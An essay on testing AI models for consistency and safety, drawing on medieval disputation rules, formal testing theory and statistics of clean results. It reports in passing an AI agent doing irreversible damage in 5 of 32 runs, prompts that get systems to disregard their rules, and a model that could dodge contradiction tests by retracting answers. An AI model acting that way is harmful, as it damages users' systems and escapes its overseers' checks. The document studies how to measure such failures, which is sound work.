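A respondent can easily misapply a rule by answering truthfully when the rule requires a different answer. Suppose he is in Oxford but has agreed to say he is in Rome. The opponent says "Rome is in Italy", and he grants it because it is true. The opponent then says "You are in Italy." This follows from what he has already said, so he should grant it. If he forgets the game and answers truthfully, he denies it, and his three commitments can't all be true, although any two of them can. Had the opponent ended the game before mentioning Italy, the transcript would have contained no contradiction. The new topic exposed a fault in the respondent's reasoning, but the positum was consistent throughout.

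Changing the subject was not enough to catch him, though. He could have granted or denied "Rome is in Italy" without contradicting the positum. Only "You are in Italy" could catch him, because his earlier answers had already settled it. A tester who moves from transfers to mortgages to opening hours without connecting them gives the respondent almost no opportunity to contradict himself. The number of questions in a session is therefore a poor measure of how hard the tester tried. A better measure would be the number of questions that earlier answers had already settled, and the game about the bishop had only one.

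An inconsistent positum is the other route to a contradiction. Burley's respondent should refuse one, but it can be hard to recognise. One of Burley's puzzles starts from "You are in Rome or you must grant that you are in Rome," which looks harmless. The opponent then says "You must grant that you are in Rome." Nothing so far obliges the respondent to grant this, so he denies it. But if that half of the positum is false, the other half must be true, so he must now grant that he is in Rome, which he has just denied that he must do. Uckelman's papers differ on how Burley resolved this. According to *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages*, he held that the respondent should have refused the positum. According to her other 2012 paper, he held that the respondent should have rejected a later step in the argument.

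The puzzle depends on a sentence about the game whose truth changes during play. The induction proof assumes that truth values stay fixed. Burley made the same assumption when he advised that all answers should refer to one instant, and testers have to make it too when they compare answers.

New topics aren't strictly needed to expose an inconsistent positum, though they may make the contradiction easier to see. In ordinary logic, someone can always derive a contradiction from an inconsistent sentence using only the terms it already contains. Uckelman's reason is therefore stronger as a warning about the respondent than about the positum.

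The system prompt, which an AI assistant accepts before the first question, is the nearest thing it has to a positum. If the bank's prompt contains two conflicting fee rules, a tester could draw a contradiction from a model that reasons perfectly. The transcript alone may not show whether the prompt or the model was at fault, so it is worth reading the prompt before blaming the model.

### A closed vocabulary with three propositions

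If the tester can't raise new topics, a finite session can settle much more. Suppose a conversation about one transfer can cover only three yes-or-no questions: whether the customer has a student account, whether the money is going abroad, and whether the transfer is free. The answers can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Suppose also that the assistant has said that transfers from student accounts are free and that transfers abroad are never free.

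| Student account | Going abroad | Free | Is this possible, given what the assistant has said? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because transfers abroad are never free |
| Yes | Yes | No | No, because student transfers are free |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No, because student transfers are free |
| No | Yes | Yes | No, because transfers abroad are never free |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
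| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes |

Four combinations remain, and any one of them is enough to prove that the assistant's two statements are consistent. Each time the assistant gives a definite answer to a question that its earlier answers left open, it rules out at least one combination, so at most three such answers will leave only one. That combination determines the right answer to every other question in this vocabulary, so the session can end there. Sometimes one answer is enough. If the assistant agrees that the customer has a student account, only the third row is left.

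The tester could then check whether the assistant keeps to what it has said. Three propositions have eight possible combinations of true and false. Logically different statements about them differ in which combinations make them true, so there are only 2^8, or 256, such statements. A tester could put all of them to the assistant in an afternoon. If the assistant always treated equivalent wordings alike and never changed an answer, the tester would then have nothing left to ask. Exhaustive testing can work this way for simple machines.

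The example also shows that a respondent can be consistent in Burley's sense and still be useless as a source of information about fees. If a customer with a student account really is sending money abroad, a respondent who followed Burley's rules would stay consistent by granting that she has a student account and denying that the money is going abroad, because his earlier statements rule it out. A bank's assistant can't deny a true fact about a customer's transfer, so it would have to give up one of the two fee rules.

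### Why no fixed session length is enough in a richer language

The table works because all the possible situations fit into a short list. They don't fit when the language can say "every" and "some" without limiting how many things there are. For example, it is consistent to say that there is at least one transfer, that every transfer is followed by a later one, and that no transfer is later than itself. But since C is later than A whenever C is later than B and B is later than A, all three statements can be true only if there are infinitely many transfers. Someone who checked situations with one transfer, then two, then three would never reach one that fits.

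Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that a contradiction can be derived in a finite number of steps from any inconsistent set of statements in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". An opponent who worked through all possible derivations, shortest first, would eventually find the contradiction. But there is no general way to calculate the maximum length of the search. If there were, the opponent could search up to that length and, if no contradiction had turned up, conclude that the statements were consistent. This would be a mechanical method for deciding the consistency of every set of statements in this logic, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

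Turing's work on computing machines provides a concrete example. We can describe a computer program step by step in logical statements, then add the statement that it never stops. If the program does stop after a billion steps, the statements are inconsistent, and the obvious way to show this is to follow the program through all billion steps. If it never stops, the statements are consistent and the search for a contradiction goes on forever. In general, an opponent partway through the search can't tell which case he is in. A long enough search will find any inconsistency, but failing to find one in a given time doesn't prove that there is none.

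One can still often prove consistency in a rich language by describing a situation in which all the statements are true. "The respondent is a bishop visiting Rome" does this for the medieval game, and a reader of an assistant's transcript can try the same thing. However, no method works for every transcript.

A respondent could also use this idea in advance by choosing one complete imaginary situation and answering every question from it. He would then never contradict himself in any session, whatever the order of the questions. Catarina Dutilh Novaes considers this strategy in *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (2005) and rejects it as impractical, because the respondent doesn't know what the positum will be until the game begins, and the language is too rich for anyone to decide the truth of every sentence beforehand.

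### What the speaker has said, and what the speaker will say next

Later questions cannot change whether the statements in a finished transcript are consistent. If a reader finds a situation in which all of them are true, that proves they are consistent. But the speaker's answers to later questions may conflict with the old ones, and how likely that is depends on the speaker.

The induction proof holds only if the respondent follows the rules, which no finite session can establish. One respondent might always follow Burley's rules, while another follows them for a hundred answers and then answers at random. Their first hundred answers can be identical, so a tester who stops there has the same evidence about both, whatever subjects came up. An open vocabulary gives a respondent more ways to go wrong, but the same problem would arise with a vocabulary of three propositions, because the unreliable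 respondent could change an old answer as soon as the tester repeated a question.

A respondent could also stay consistent by doubting everything after the positum, but Uckelman notes that this breaks the rules, which require him to grant some sentences and deny others. Dutilh Novaes (2010), in *A deontic-pragmatic interpretation of obligationes*, adds that if you doubt a sentence, you shouldn't grant anything that implies it or deny anything that follows from it. Suppose the bank's assistant says it doesn't know whether the branch is open on the 25th, and later says that the branch is open every day of the month. Unless it learned something in between, the two answers don't fit together, but a commitment set that records only what it grants and denies would contain no contradiction. Dutilh Novaes therefore keeps a second set for the sentences the respondent has doubted, and a tester could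 do the same.

### Swyneshed's rules and the purpose of the game

Roger Swyneshed, who wrote between 1330 and 1335, disliked two results of Burley's rules. An opponent could force a respondent to grant any falsehood compatible with the positum, and the respondent might have to answer the same sentence differently at different times. According to Uckelman, Swyneshed removed both by redefining relevance. Under his rules, a sentence is relevant only if the positum alone settles it, so the respondent ignores his other answers when judging relevance.

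In the game about the bishop, Swyneshed's respondent accepts that he is in Rome. He grants "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" because it is irrelevant and true. He then denies that he is a bishop because that is irrelevant and false. The three answers can't all be true. Swyneshed accepted this, writing that "three incompatible propositions must be granted, and four, and so on". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he allowed contradictory triads like this in a disputation, but not contradictory pairs. A reader who compared the answers two at a time would find no contradiction.

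In return, the respondent gives the same three answers whatever order the questions come in. Uckelman argues that this leaves the opponent with almost nothing to do. He could hand over a list of sentences and leave, whereas Burley's opponent builds each question on the last answer. Benchmarks differ from red-teaming in much the same way. Swyneshed won some followers, but by the end of the fourteenth century most logicians had gone back to Burley's approach.

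Burley's rules prevent contradictions within a session but let the answers vary with the order of the questions. Swyneshed's rules keep the answers the same in any order but allow contradictions. The respondent faces this trade-off because the statement he must defend, the positum, is false. If it were true and he answered every question truthfully, he would be consistent under either set of rules.

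Richard Kilvington, and after him an anonymous author of the 1330s, proposed a rule that would have secured both kinds of consistency. The respondent should answer as things would be if the positum were true. If he were in Rome, he still wouldn't be a bishop, so he should deny both the "or" sentence and "You are a bishop", in whichever order they come. But to follow this rule he has to work out what else would be different if he were in Rome, and he can't do that by logic alone. Most medieval authors rejected the idea. The same choice of rules comes up when a tester asks a model to play a character or to reason from a false premise. The model might give a true but irrelevant answer that fits badly with the premise, and whether this counts as a failure depends on which rules the tester has in mind.

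Historians disagree about what the disputations were for, and according to Uckelman no record of an actual one was known when she wrote. Dutilh Novaes at first read Burley's version as a game of consistency maintenance, in which the aim is simply to avoid contradiction. Swyneshed's rules permit contradictions, so they don't fit that reading, and Dutilh Novaes (2006) concluded that his version tested whether a respondent could recognise what follows from what. By 2010 she thought the first reading was incomplete even for Burley, because it didn't explain what it means to be obliged to a statement. On her later account, the disputations model how people manage commitments, and anyone who grants a statement is also committed to everything that follows from it, including consequences nobody has mentioned.

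That account fits an open vocabulary well. A respondent who has granted that he is in Rome and that Rome is in Italy is already committed to being in Italy. If he also grants that Italy is in Europe, he is committed to being in Europe. When the opponent finally says "You are in Italy", he is only checking whether the respondent will honour a commitment he already has.

### A language model as the respondent

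A language model under test is in roughly the same position as the medieval respondent. The tester chooses the topics, can build each question on earlier answers, and decides when to stop. But several differences prevent testers from applying the induction proof to a model.

Most importantly, nothing binds a model to Burley's rules. Training makes consistent answers more likely, but unless other software checks each answer, the model can still contradict its earlier ones. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests, even the best model's proofs sometimes conflicted with its own judgments.

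A model also samples its answers, so it might grant a sentence in one run and deny it in another after the same conversation. Suppose a model correctly answers 99 percent of the questions that its earlier answers have settled, and its errors are independent. It would get through fifty such questions without a mistake about 60 percent of the time (0.99 to the fiftieth power), even though it is certain to contradict itself eventually if the tester keeps asking them.

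Medieval respondents answered with a word or two, and Uckelman stresses that they never asserted anything of their own devising. A model may answer a short question with a page of text and commit itself to a dozen claims that the tester didn't ask for. Someone has to extract these claims and decide what each one means before checking them for contradictions. A model can also take back an answer, which Burley's respondent could not. If every apology cancels the earlier statement, a model that apologises whenever a tester catches a contradiction can never fail the test.

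Finally, a user can clear the conversation and start again. The new session keeps the system prompt but, if the system has no memory feature, none of the earlier commitments. By Burley's standard, opposite answers in the two sessions don't conflict. Starting again also lets testers, unlike medieval opponents, return to the same point in a conversation as often as they like, to repeat a question or try a different one, and see how often the model goes wrong there.

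*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes software that reverses the roles, with a language model as the opponent and a human expert as the respondent. The expert states and denies claims about a subject, and the model flags "tensions", which are groups of claims and denials that appear incompatible. The expert can withdraw a claim, refine it, or reject the objection. False alarms do little harm because the expert has the final say.

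Allen tried the system on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. The respondent was an expert who had helped edit the family of standards that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten claims from the passage and raised seven challenges, six of which matched design problems that the standard's developers had documented independently. By the end, the expert had nineteen commitments and no unresolved tensions. The match with the documented problems is encouraging, but it comes from one case with one expert, and Allen says the case tested how well the system organises an expert's knowledge, not whether it finds conflicts the expert had overlooked.

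Allen also acknowledges that the system has no remedy for tensions that the model misses. The expert never hears about them, and the model "cannot identify what it cannot identify". So when a session ends with no unresolved tensions, the expert has answered every objection the model raised, but other conflicts may remain. Testers could estimate how much the model misses by planting known conflicts among the expert's claims and counting how many it finds.

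## Which properties a finite test can settle

If the bank's assistant contradicts itself in a session, the transcript proves that it can, and nothing that happens later will change that. Some other faults can't be proved by any finite transcript. If the bank promises that the assistant will eventually answer every complaint, a customer who has waited a month hasn't proved the promise false, because the answer might come tomorrow. Computer scientists have a general theory of this difference that shows which claims about consistency a tester can refute and when a finite set of tests can prove one.

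### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions. They describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that have it. (A run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever.)

- A safety property is one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Something bad has happened at an identifiable point, and nothing can undo it.
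- A liveness property is one where every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. It is never too late for the good thing to happen.

"The assistant always greets the customer first" is a safety property in this sense of "safety", which has nothing to do with harm. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a program that always produces the right answer never stops with a wrong one (safety) and eventually stops (liveness). A finite transcript can refute the safety part but not the liveness part.

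A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the bank promises an answer within three days, the customer can prove on the fourth day that it broke its promise. Deadlines matter for contradictions too, because a language model, unlike Burley's respondent, can take an answer back. If the rule only requires the model to correct every contradiction eventually, no finite transcript can show a violation. A tester who wants to be able to detect violations might require a correction within two turns.

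### Properties that compare several runs

When two customers get different fees for the same transfer, a tester can see the fault only by comparing the two transcripts. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) extended the theory to such cases. A hyperproperty is a property of the whole set of runs that a system can produce. A tester may need several runs to refute one, so the paper describes an observer who can reset the system at any time and start another run, as testers do when they open a new chat.

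A hyperproperty is k-safe if every violation can be exposed with at most k runs. "The same question always gets the same answer" is 2-safe. Suppose an assistant must never reveal a customer's whole four-digit PIN, even across sessions. If it reveals a different digit in each of four sessions, a tester needs all four transcripts to prove the violation. Clarkson and Schneider also proved that any k-safe hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of that system, run side by side and treated as one. In practice, a tester can join two transcripts into one record and search it for a mismatch.

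Averages are harder to refute. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on a system's mean response time. However slow the observed runs are, enough quick ones could still bring the mean below the limit, so no finite set of observations can refute the claim that the system meets it. Failure rates are similar. An assistant that asks before 99 percent of transfers could make ten in a row without asking. The chance of this is one in 10^20 if the transfers are independent, so a tester who saw it would reasonably reject the 99 percent figure, even though the observations don't logically rule it out.

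Small changes in a claim can therefore change what it takes to refute it:

| Claim about the bank's assistant | What can refute it |
|---|---|
| It never contradicts itself within a session. | One transcript |
| It eventually corrects any contradiction. | No finite transcript |
| It corrects any contradiction within two turns. | One transcript |
| It quotes the same fee however the customer words the question. | Two transcripts |
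| It quotes the same fee in at least 99 percent of sessions. | Strictly speaking, no finite set of transcripts |

Of the six kinds of consistency, the three that show in one transcript are safety properties, although it takes two transcripts to show that words and actions disagree if the assistant states its rule in one session and breaks it in another. Consistency under repetition and consistency under rewording are 2-safe. But a model that samples its answers will usually fail the strict versions of these two eventually, so testers often replace them with claims about rates. Agreement between testing and use is already a claim about rates.

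### When a finite set of tests is a proof

A transcript can refute a safety property, but it can't prove one without further information about the system. As Lee and Yannakakis explain in *Conformance Testing*, for any sequence of tests, someone could build a faulty machine that responds correctly to exactly that sequence. The tester needs a reason to rule such machines out, and a limit on the machine's size can provide one.

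The theory concerns finite state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and the input and current state alone determine its response and its next state. For example, a bank's telephone menu might have two states, English and Polish, and two buttons, G and L. G plays a greeting in the current language, and L beeps and switches the language. Every call starts in English. The tester can hang up and call again but can't see the menu's internal workings.

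Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed how to build a complete set of tests for a machine like this. The tester needs a way to tell the states apart, which here is just to press G. The tester also needs sequences that reach each state and try each button there. These are G, L, LG and LL, together with the empty sequence. The tester adds a G to each, to check which state the menu ended in, and drops any test that is only the beginning of a longer one. Three calls remain:

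| Buttons pressed | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| G, G | English, English |
| L, G, G | beep, Polish, Polish |
| L, L, G | beep, beep, English |

If the menu has at most two states, three correct calls prove that it will respond correctly to button sequences of any length. The two greetings show that it has at least two states, so it has exactly two, and the greeting identifies the current one. Together, the calls try both buttons in both states and check the response and resulting language each time, which covers every step the menu can take.

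Now suppose that the menu might have a third state. Imagine a faulty menu that can't switch to Polish once it has played the English greeting. It needs an extra state to record that it has played the greeting, and it passes all three calls. The sequence G, L, G exposes it. To catch every fault that involves one extra state, Chow's method tries each button before the final G, which makes six calls. But a menu that jams after two English greetings has two extra states and passes all six. In this example the number of calls is 3 × 2^k for k extra states:

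| Extra states allowed | Calls in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 3,072 |
| 20 | 3,145,728 |
| 30 | 3,221,225,472 |

The number doubles with each extra state because the menu has two buttons. With ten buttons, it would grow tenfold. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the machine, and calls the exponential growth unavoidable.

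Edward Moore had posed the general problem in 1956. According to *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024), his example of a combination lock shows that he already knew how fast the number of tests grows. A lock responds the same way to every wrong code, so only the right code can distinguish it from a lock that never opens. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently showed that if the number of extra states is fixed, the size of the test set grows only polynomially with the size of the design.

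Chow tried the method by hand on real designs. For a process-control module with five states and four inputs, 48 tests revealed a subtle error that common kinds of coverage could have missed. A graphics language with seven states and eighteen inputs took about 400 tests, which found eight errors. In each case he assumed that the correct design had no more states than the one he was testing. The proof depends on this estimate, which he left to human judgment.

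Recent work replaces the limit on states with other assumptions. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) adapts Chow's method to a wider class of machines and assumes that every state can be reached by a known sequence followed by at most k further inputs. This assumption allows many more hidden states, but the tests still miss a combination lock whose code is long enough.

### Why coverage is not enough

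Software teams often measure testing by branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests have run. For the telephone menu, the single call L, G, L, G covers every branch because it presses both buttons in both languages. If a faulty menu switched to Polish after playing the English greeting, this call would still get the correct responses (a beep, Polish, a beep and English) and end before anyone could hear the mistake. Full coverage can therefore miss a fault even in a machine with only two states. The call G, G would catch this one because the second greeting would be in Polish. Chow makes the general point that branch coverage finds wrong responses but can miss moves to the wrong state.

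A list of the subjects that red-teamers tried is also a weaker kind of coverage. It shows that the assistant answered questions about mortgages and questions about transfers, but not how it answers questions about transfers after a long argument about mortgages, because everything said so far in a conversation can affect the next answer.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare red-teaming with software testing. They borrow the term "path-complexity catastrophe" for the exponential growth in the number of routes through a program. A program with thirty yes-or-no branches in a row can have more than a billion routes. Since nobody can test them all, Spelda and Stritecky conclude that any claim about overall reliability is a prediction that depends on assumptions about how the errors are distributed. This conclusion holds when testers choose the cases.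 A tester who draws trials at random from a fixed distribution doesn't have to assume where the errors are, although the result applies only to that distribution.

### A language model is finite too

A defender of exhaustive testing could object that a language model is finite. Its weights are fixed, its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is limited, and the operator can set it to give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a tester could in principle try them all.

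The objection is correct, and counting shows how little it helps. Suppose that the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, or 10^5. A prompt of exactly ten tokens, which is a short sentence, has ten positions to fill, so there are

(10^5)^10 = 10^50

possible prompts. At a billion billion prompts a second, trying them all would take more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe. Each added token multiplies the number by 100,000, and many models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. The computer scientist Jan Peleska makes the same concession about software in general. Hardware limits make every system finite, but the number of states is too large for this kind of testing to be practical.

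Most of those 10^50 prompts are gibberish that no customer would type. But even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 10^100 plausible prompts of a hundred tokens, the length of a medium-sized paragraph.

The counting argument rules out trying every prompt one by one, but not a proof that covers many prompts together, of the kind Dijkstra wanted for his multiplying circuit.

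### What Vassilev proves

A stronger claim of impossibility is that no defence can ever be complete. In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, said that a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev implies there will always be some prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its rules. The theorem in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, is much narrower.

It concerns a policy that blocks certain prompts, and a checker, which is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof is valid. The theorem says that for any checker there is a true statement that it will not accept, whatever proof it gets. The statement in question is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks and n is a number of bits. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

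1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of some of them.
2. Suppose that the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt. Then someone could write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
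3. This program contains the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If n is large enough, the whole program has fewer than n bits.
4. A program of fewer than n bits has now output a prompt that, according to the accepted proof, no such program can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof.

The truth that the checker can't verify is about how far the prompt x can be compressed, not whether x gets past the guardrails. By definition, the policy blocks x. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. A useless system that blocked every prompt would satisfy all the conditions of the theorem, and no prompt would evade it.

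Vassilev's version for real systems with limited context windows is weaker still. If short programs can output every blocked prompt, the statement is false, and a checker is correct to reject it. Otherwise, the proof works only if n is larger than the search program, which includes the checker. But n can hardly be larger than the longest prompt, because a program can always print a prompt in full. A million tokens of text take up about 32 million bits, so a neural network checker with a billion parameters is bigger than any prompt that fits in a window of that size, and the argument fails.

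NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover from failures. This advice is sensible, but the case for it comes from experience. Vassilev cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded at a nearly perfect rate.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about equivalent wordings. In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest time and can have two treatments that deliver the drug at different rates. The answer is to use only the faster one. If each rate is written as an ordinary fraction, a simple program can always answer correctly.

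But one can also describe a number by giving instructions for computing its digits. The paradox is that an AI that accepts every such description and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. Suppose the first rate is one half. The second is also one half unless a certain program eventually stops, in which case it is slightly higher if the program prints "yes" and slightly lower if it prints "no". The later the program stops, the smaller the difference. In every case the second rate equals some ordinary fraction, but by Turing's result no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. An AI that must always answer will therefore sometimes have to choose a treatment without knowing which is faster.

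Bastounis and colleagues also prove that an AI can accept every wording and never be wrong if it answers only when it has a proof and otherwise says "I don't know" after a set number of minutes. With enough time, it will solve every problem in the collection that has a single right answer.

They use "consistent reasoning" to mean giving correct answers to every equivalent wording, which is more than agreement between answers. Their result doesn't show that a given model will fail on ordinary questions. They can construct sentences on which an AI fails, but their upper limit on the length of these sentences is slightly more than the length of the AI's own program. For a large language model, this is far more than the context window holds. They note that shorter failing sentences also exist, but a customer asking about a £3 fee is unlikely to type one.

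Despite both theorems, a tester can prove that a particular system is correct on a narrow task by trying every input, as with the assistant that always gave the same answers to forty set questions. A form that asks for the account type, the destination and the size of the transfer, with ten options for each, has only 1,000 possible inputs. But if the bank adds a comment box and passes the text to the model, ten-token comments alone again give 10^50 possibilities.

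## How much a clean result shows, in numbers

The bank can't test every sentence a customer might type, but it can draw test sessions at random from the kind its customers hold. A clean result then puts an upper limit on how often the assistant fails in such sessions, whichever inputs cause the failures. For the bank's 520 clean sessions, the limit was 0.57 percent.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every session has the same chance p of ending in a failure, and that no session affects another. One session passes with probability 1 − p, and n sessions all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

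(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 520, this rate is 0.574 percent. At any higher failure rate, 520 sessions would include at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

For small p, the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After thirty operations without one, a surgeon still can't rule out a risk of about 10 percent.

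If the bank's assistant holds a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.57 percent means about 5,700 contradictions a day. The clean result is consistent with that many contradictions or with none. To lower the limit to one contradiction a day, the bank would need about three million clean sessions.

The 95 percent means that if many auditors each tested a system this way, at least 95 percent of them would arrive at a limit no lower than the true failure rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same limit for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, and warns that the confidence level is not a probability that the rate is low. The tester must also fix the number of trials in advance. A team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually get 520 clean sessions in a row from almost any system. If the system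 fails 1 percent of the time, that takes about 18,500 sessions on average.

The limit is also not an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits as cautious estimates may make worse decisions. Suppose the bank's old assistant fails in 2 percent of sessions and a new one has passed all 60 of its sessions. The limit for the new one is 4.9 percent, so a manager who read it as an estimate would keep the old assistant, even though the little evidence available favours the new one.

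### When there are a few failures

In 1934, C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method for tests that find at least one failure. If a test finds k failures in n trials, the upper end of the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would happen 2.5 percent of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would. A tester who wants only an upper limit uses 5 percent instead, which gives the formula above when there are no failures. One failure in the bank's 520 sessions would have raised the upper limit from 0.57 to 0.91 percent.

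In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the strongest AI agent tested did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task and completed the task properly in the other 27. The observed damage rate is 16 percent, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 32.8 percent. At the observed rate, an auditor who ran the task once would have an 84 percent chance of missing the problem. A 95 percent chance of seeing the damage at least once would require 18 runs, or about 55 if the true rate is at the bottom of the interval.

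The lower end is less useful for rare failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is zero whenever the test finds no failures, and that a tester may need an enormous number of samples to raise it above zero.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A regulator may have a different question, such as whether a system fails 1 percent of the time or only half as often. Kaur answers it with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the test result is under each hypothesis. Call the higher rate p and the lower rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. For a clean result in n independent trials, the ratio is

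[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

A clean result in 520 trials is about 14 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, so a regulator who began with even odds should now favour the lower rate by 14 to 1. If the two rates are 0.05 and 0.1 percent, the same result moves the odds only to 1.3 to 1, because most systems would pass at either rate.

Kaur's two theorems follow from this formula. For any given r, factor by which the odds should move, and limit on the number of trials, there is a boundary failure rate. Clean trials within the limit can move the odds far enough if the failure rate is above this boundary, but not if it is below. If the odds should double, r is one half and the limit is 100,000 trials, the boundary is about 0.0014 percent, or one failure in 72,000.

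The table gives the number of clean trials that Kaur calculates for various purposes. The hypotheses differ from row to row.

| Purpose | Rates compared | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of the lower rate | p and p/2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of passing a system that fails at rate p below 5% | p alone | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
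| Multiply the odds by 10 | p and p/2 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiply the odds by 100 | p and p/2 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The figures of 299 and 2,995 concern what Kaur calls false certification, where a system with failure rate p passes every trial. They depend only on p and come from solving the rule of three for the number of trials. A run of 299 clean trials favours a system that never fails over one that fails 1 percent of the time by 20 to 1, but it favours a system that fails 0.5 percent of the time over the same 1 percent system by only 4.5 to 1. Anyone who quotes 299 as the number of trials needed should therefore say what the trials are needed to show.

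How far the odds should move depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should require the odds to move by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials at 1 percent and 92,097 at 0.01 percent.

Kaur calls the second theorem an impossibility result, but it depends on the number of trials allowed. A limit of 100,000 is reasonable for human testers and low for automated ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled more than three million answers from each of five models. Those answers came from only 313 requests, so they aren't the independent trials the theorem requires, but generating that many answers is clearly feasible. With three million independent trials,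 the boundary would fall to about one failure in two million.

Kaur also calculates when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 trials and r of one half, the two are equally strong when p is 0.13 percent. The failure is stronger when p is lower. At 0.001 percent, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result barely changes them. The clean result is stronger when p is higher, and at 1 percent it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure.

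In that last comparison, at 1 percent, even a single failure in 520 trials favours the lower rate, and a clean result favours it more strongly. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

Showing that one system is better than another takes many more trials. Kaur finds that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23 percent. A developer could have good evidence that a new model fails less than 1 percent of the time and still be unable to show that it is better than the old one.

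### Testing for the absence of a capability

Governments often want to know that a model can't do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when a tester may conclude that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than a threshold rate, p₀. They applied their tests to published data and found that several well-known reports that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

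The sequential probability ratio test lets a tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way, by updating a likelihood ratio after every trial. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure by the model multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, and each success doubles it. The tester accepts the lower rate if the ratio falls to 1/19 and the higher rate if it reaches 19. If the model never succeeds, the test ends after 585 trials. Each success along the way adds about 138 trials, because it takes that many failures to cancel the doubling.

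This tester sets the stopping rule in advance and keeps every result, unlike the team that restarts its count. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the procedure needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

If a model has ten dangerous capabilities and each is tested for separately, with a 5 percent chance of missing it, the chance of missing at least one may be as high as 50 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for this. The simplest of their corrections, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1 percent, each test needs 528 clean trials instead of 299.

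*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections can hide real risks. This seems to be the opposite advice, but the two works start from different assumptions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* concerns experiments in which researchers presume a model gives no dangerous help until the data show otherwise, so a stricter test makes danger harder to establish. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presume that the capability is there, so a stricter test makes safety harder to establish. For the same reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* objects when researchers report "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, and asks them to show that any effect is smaller than a limit they set beforehand.

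### What counts as a separate trial

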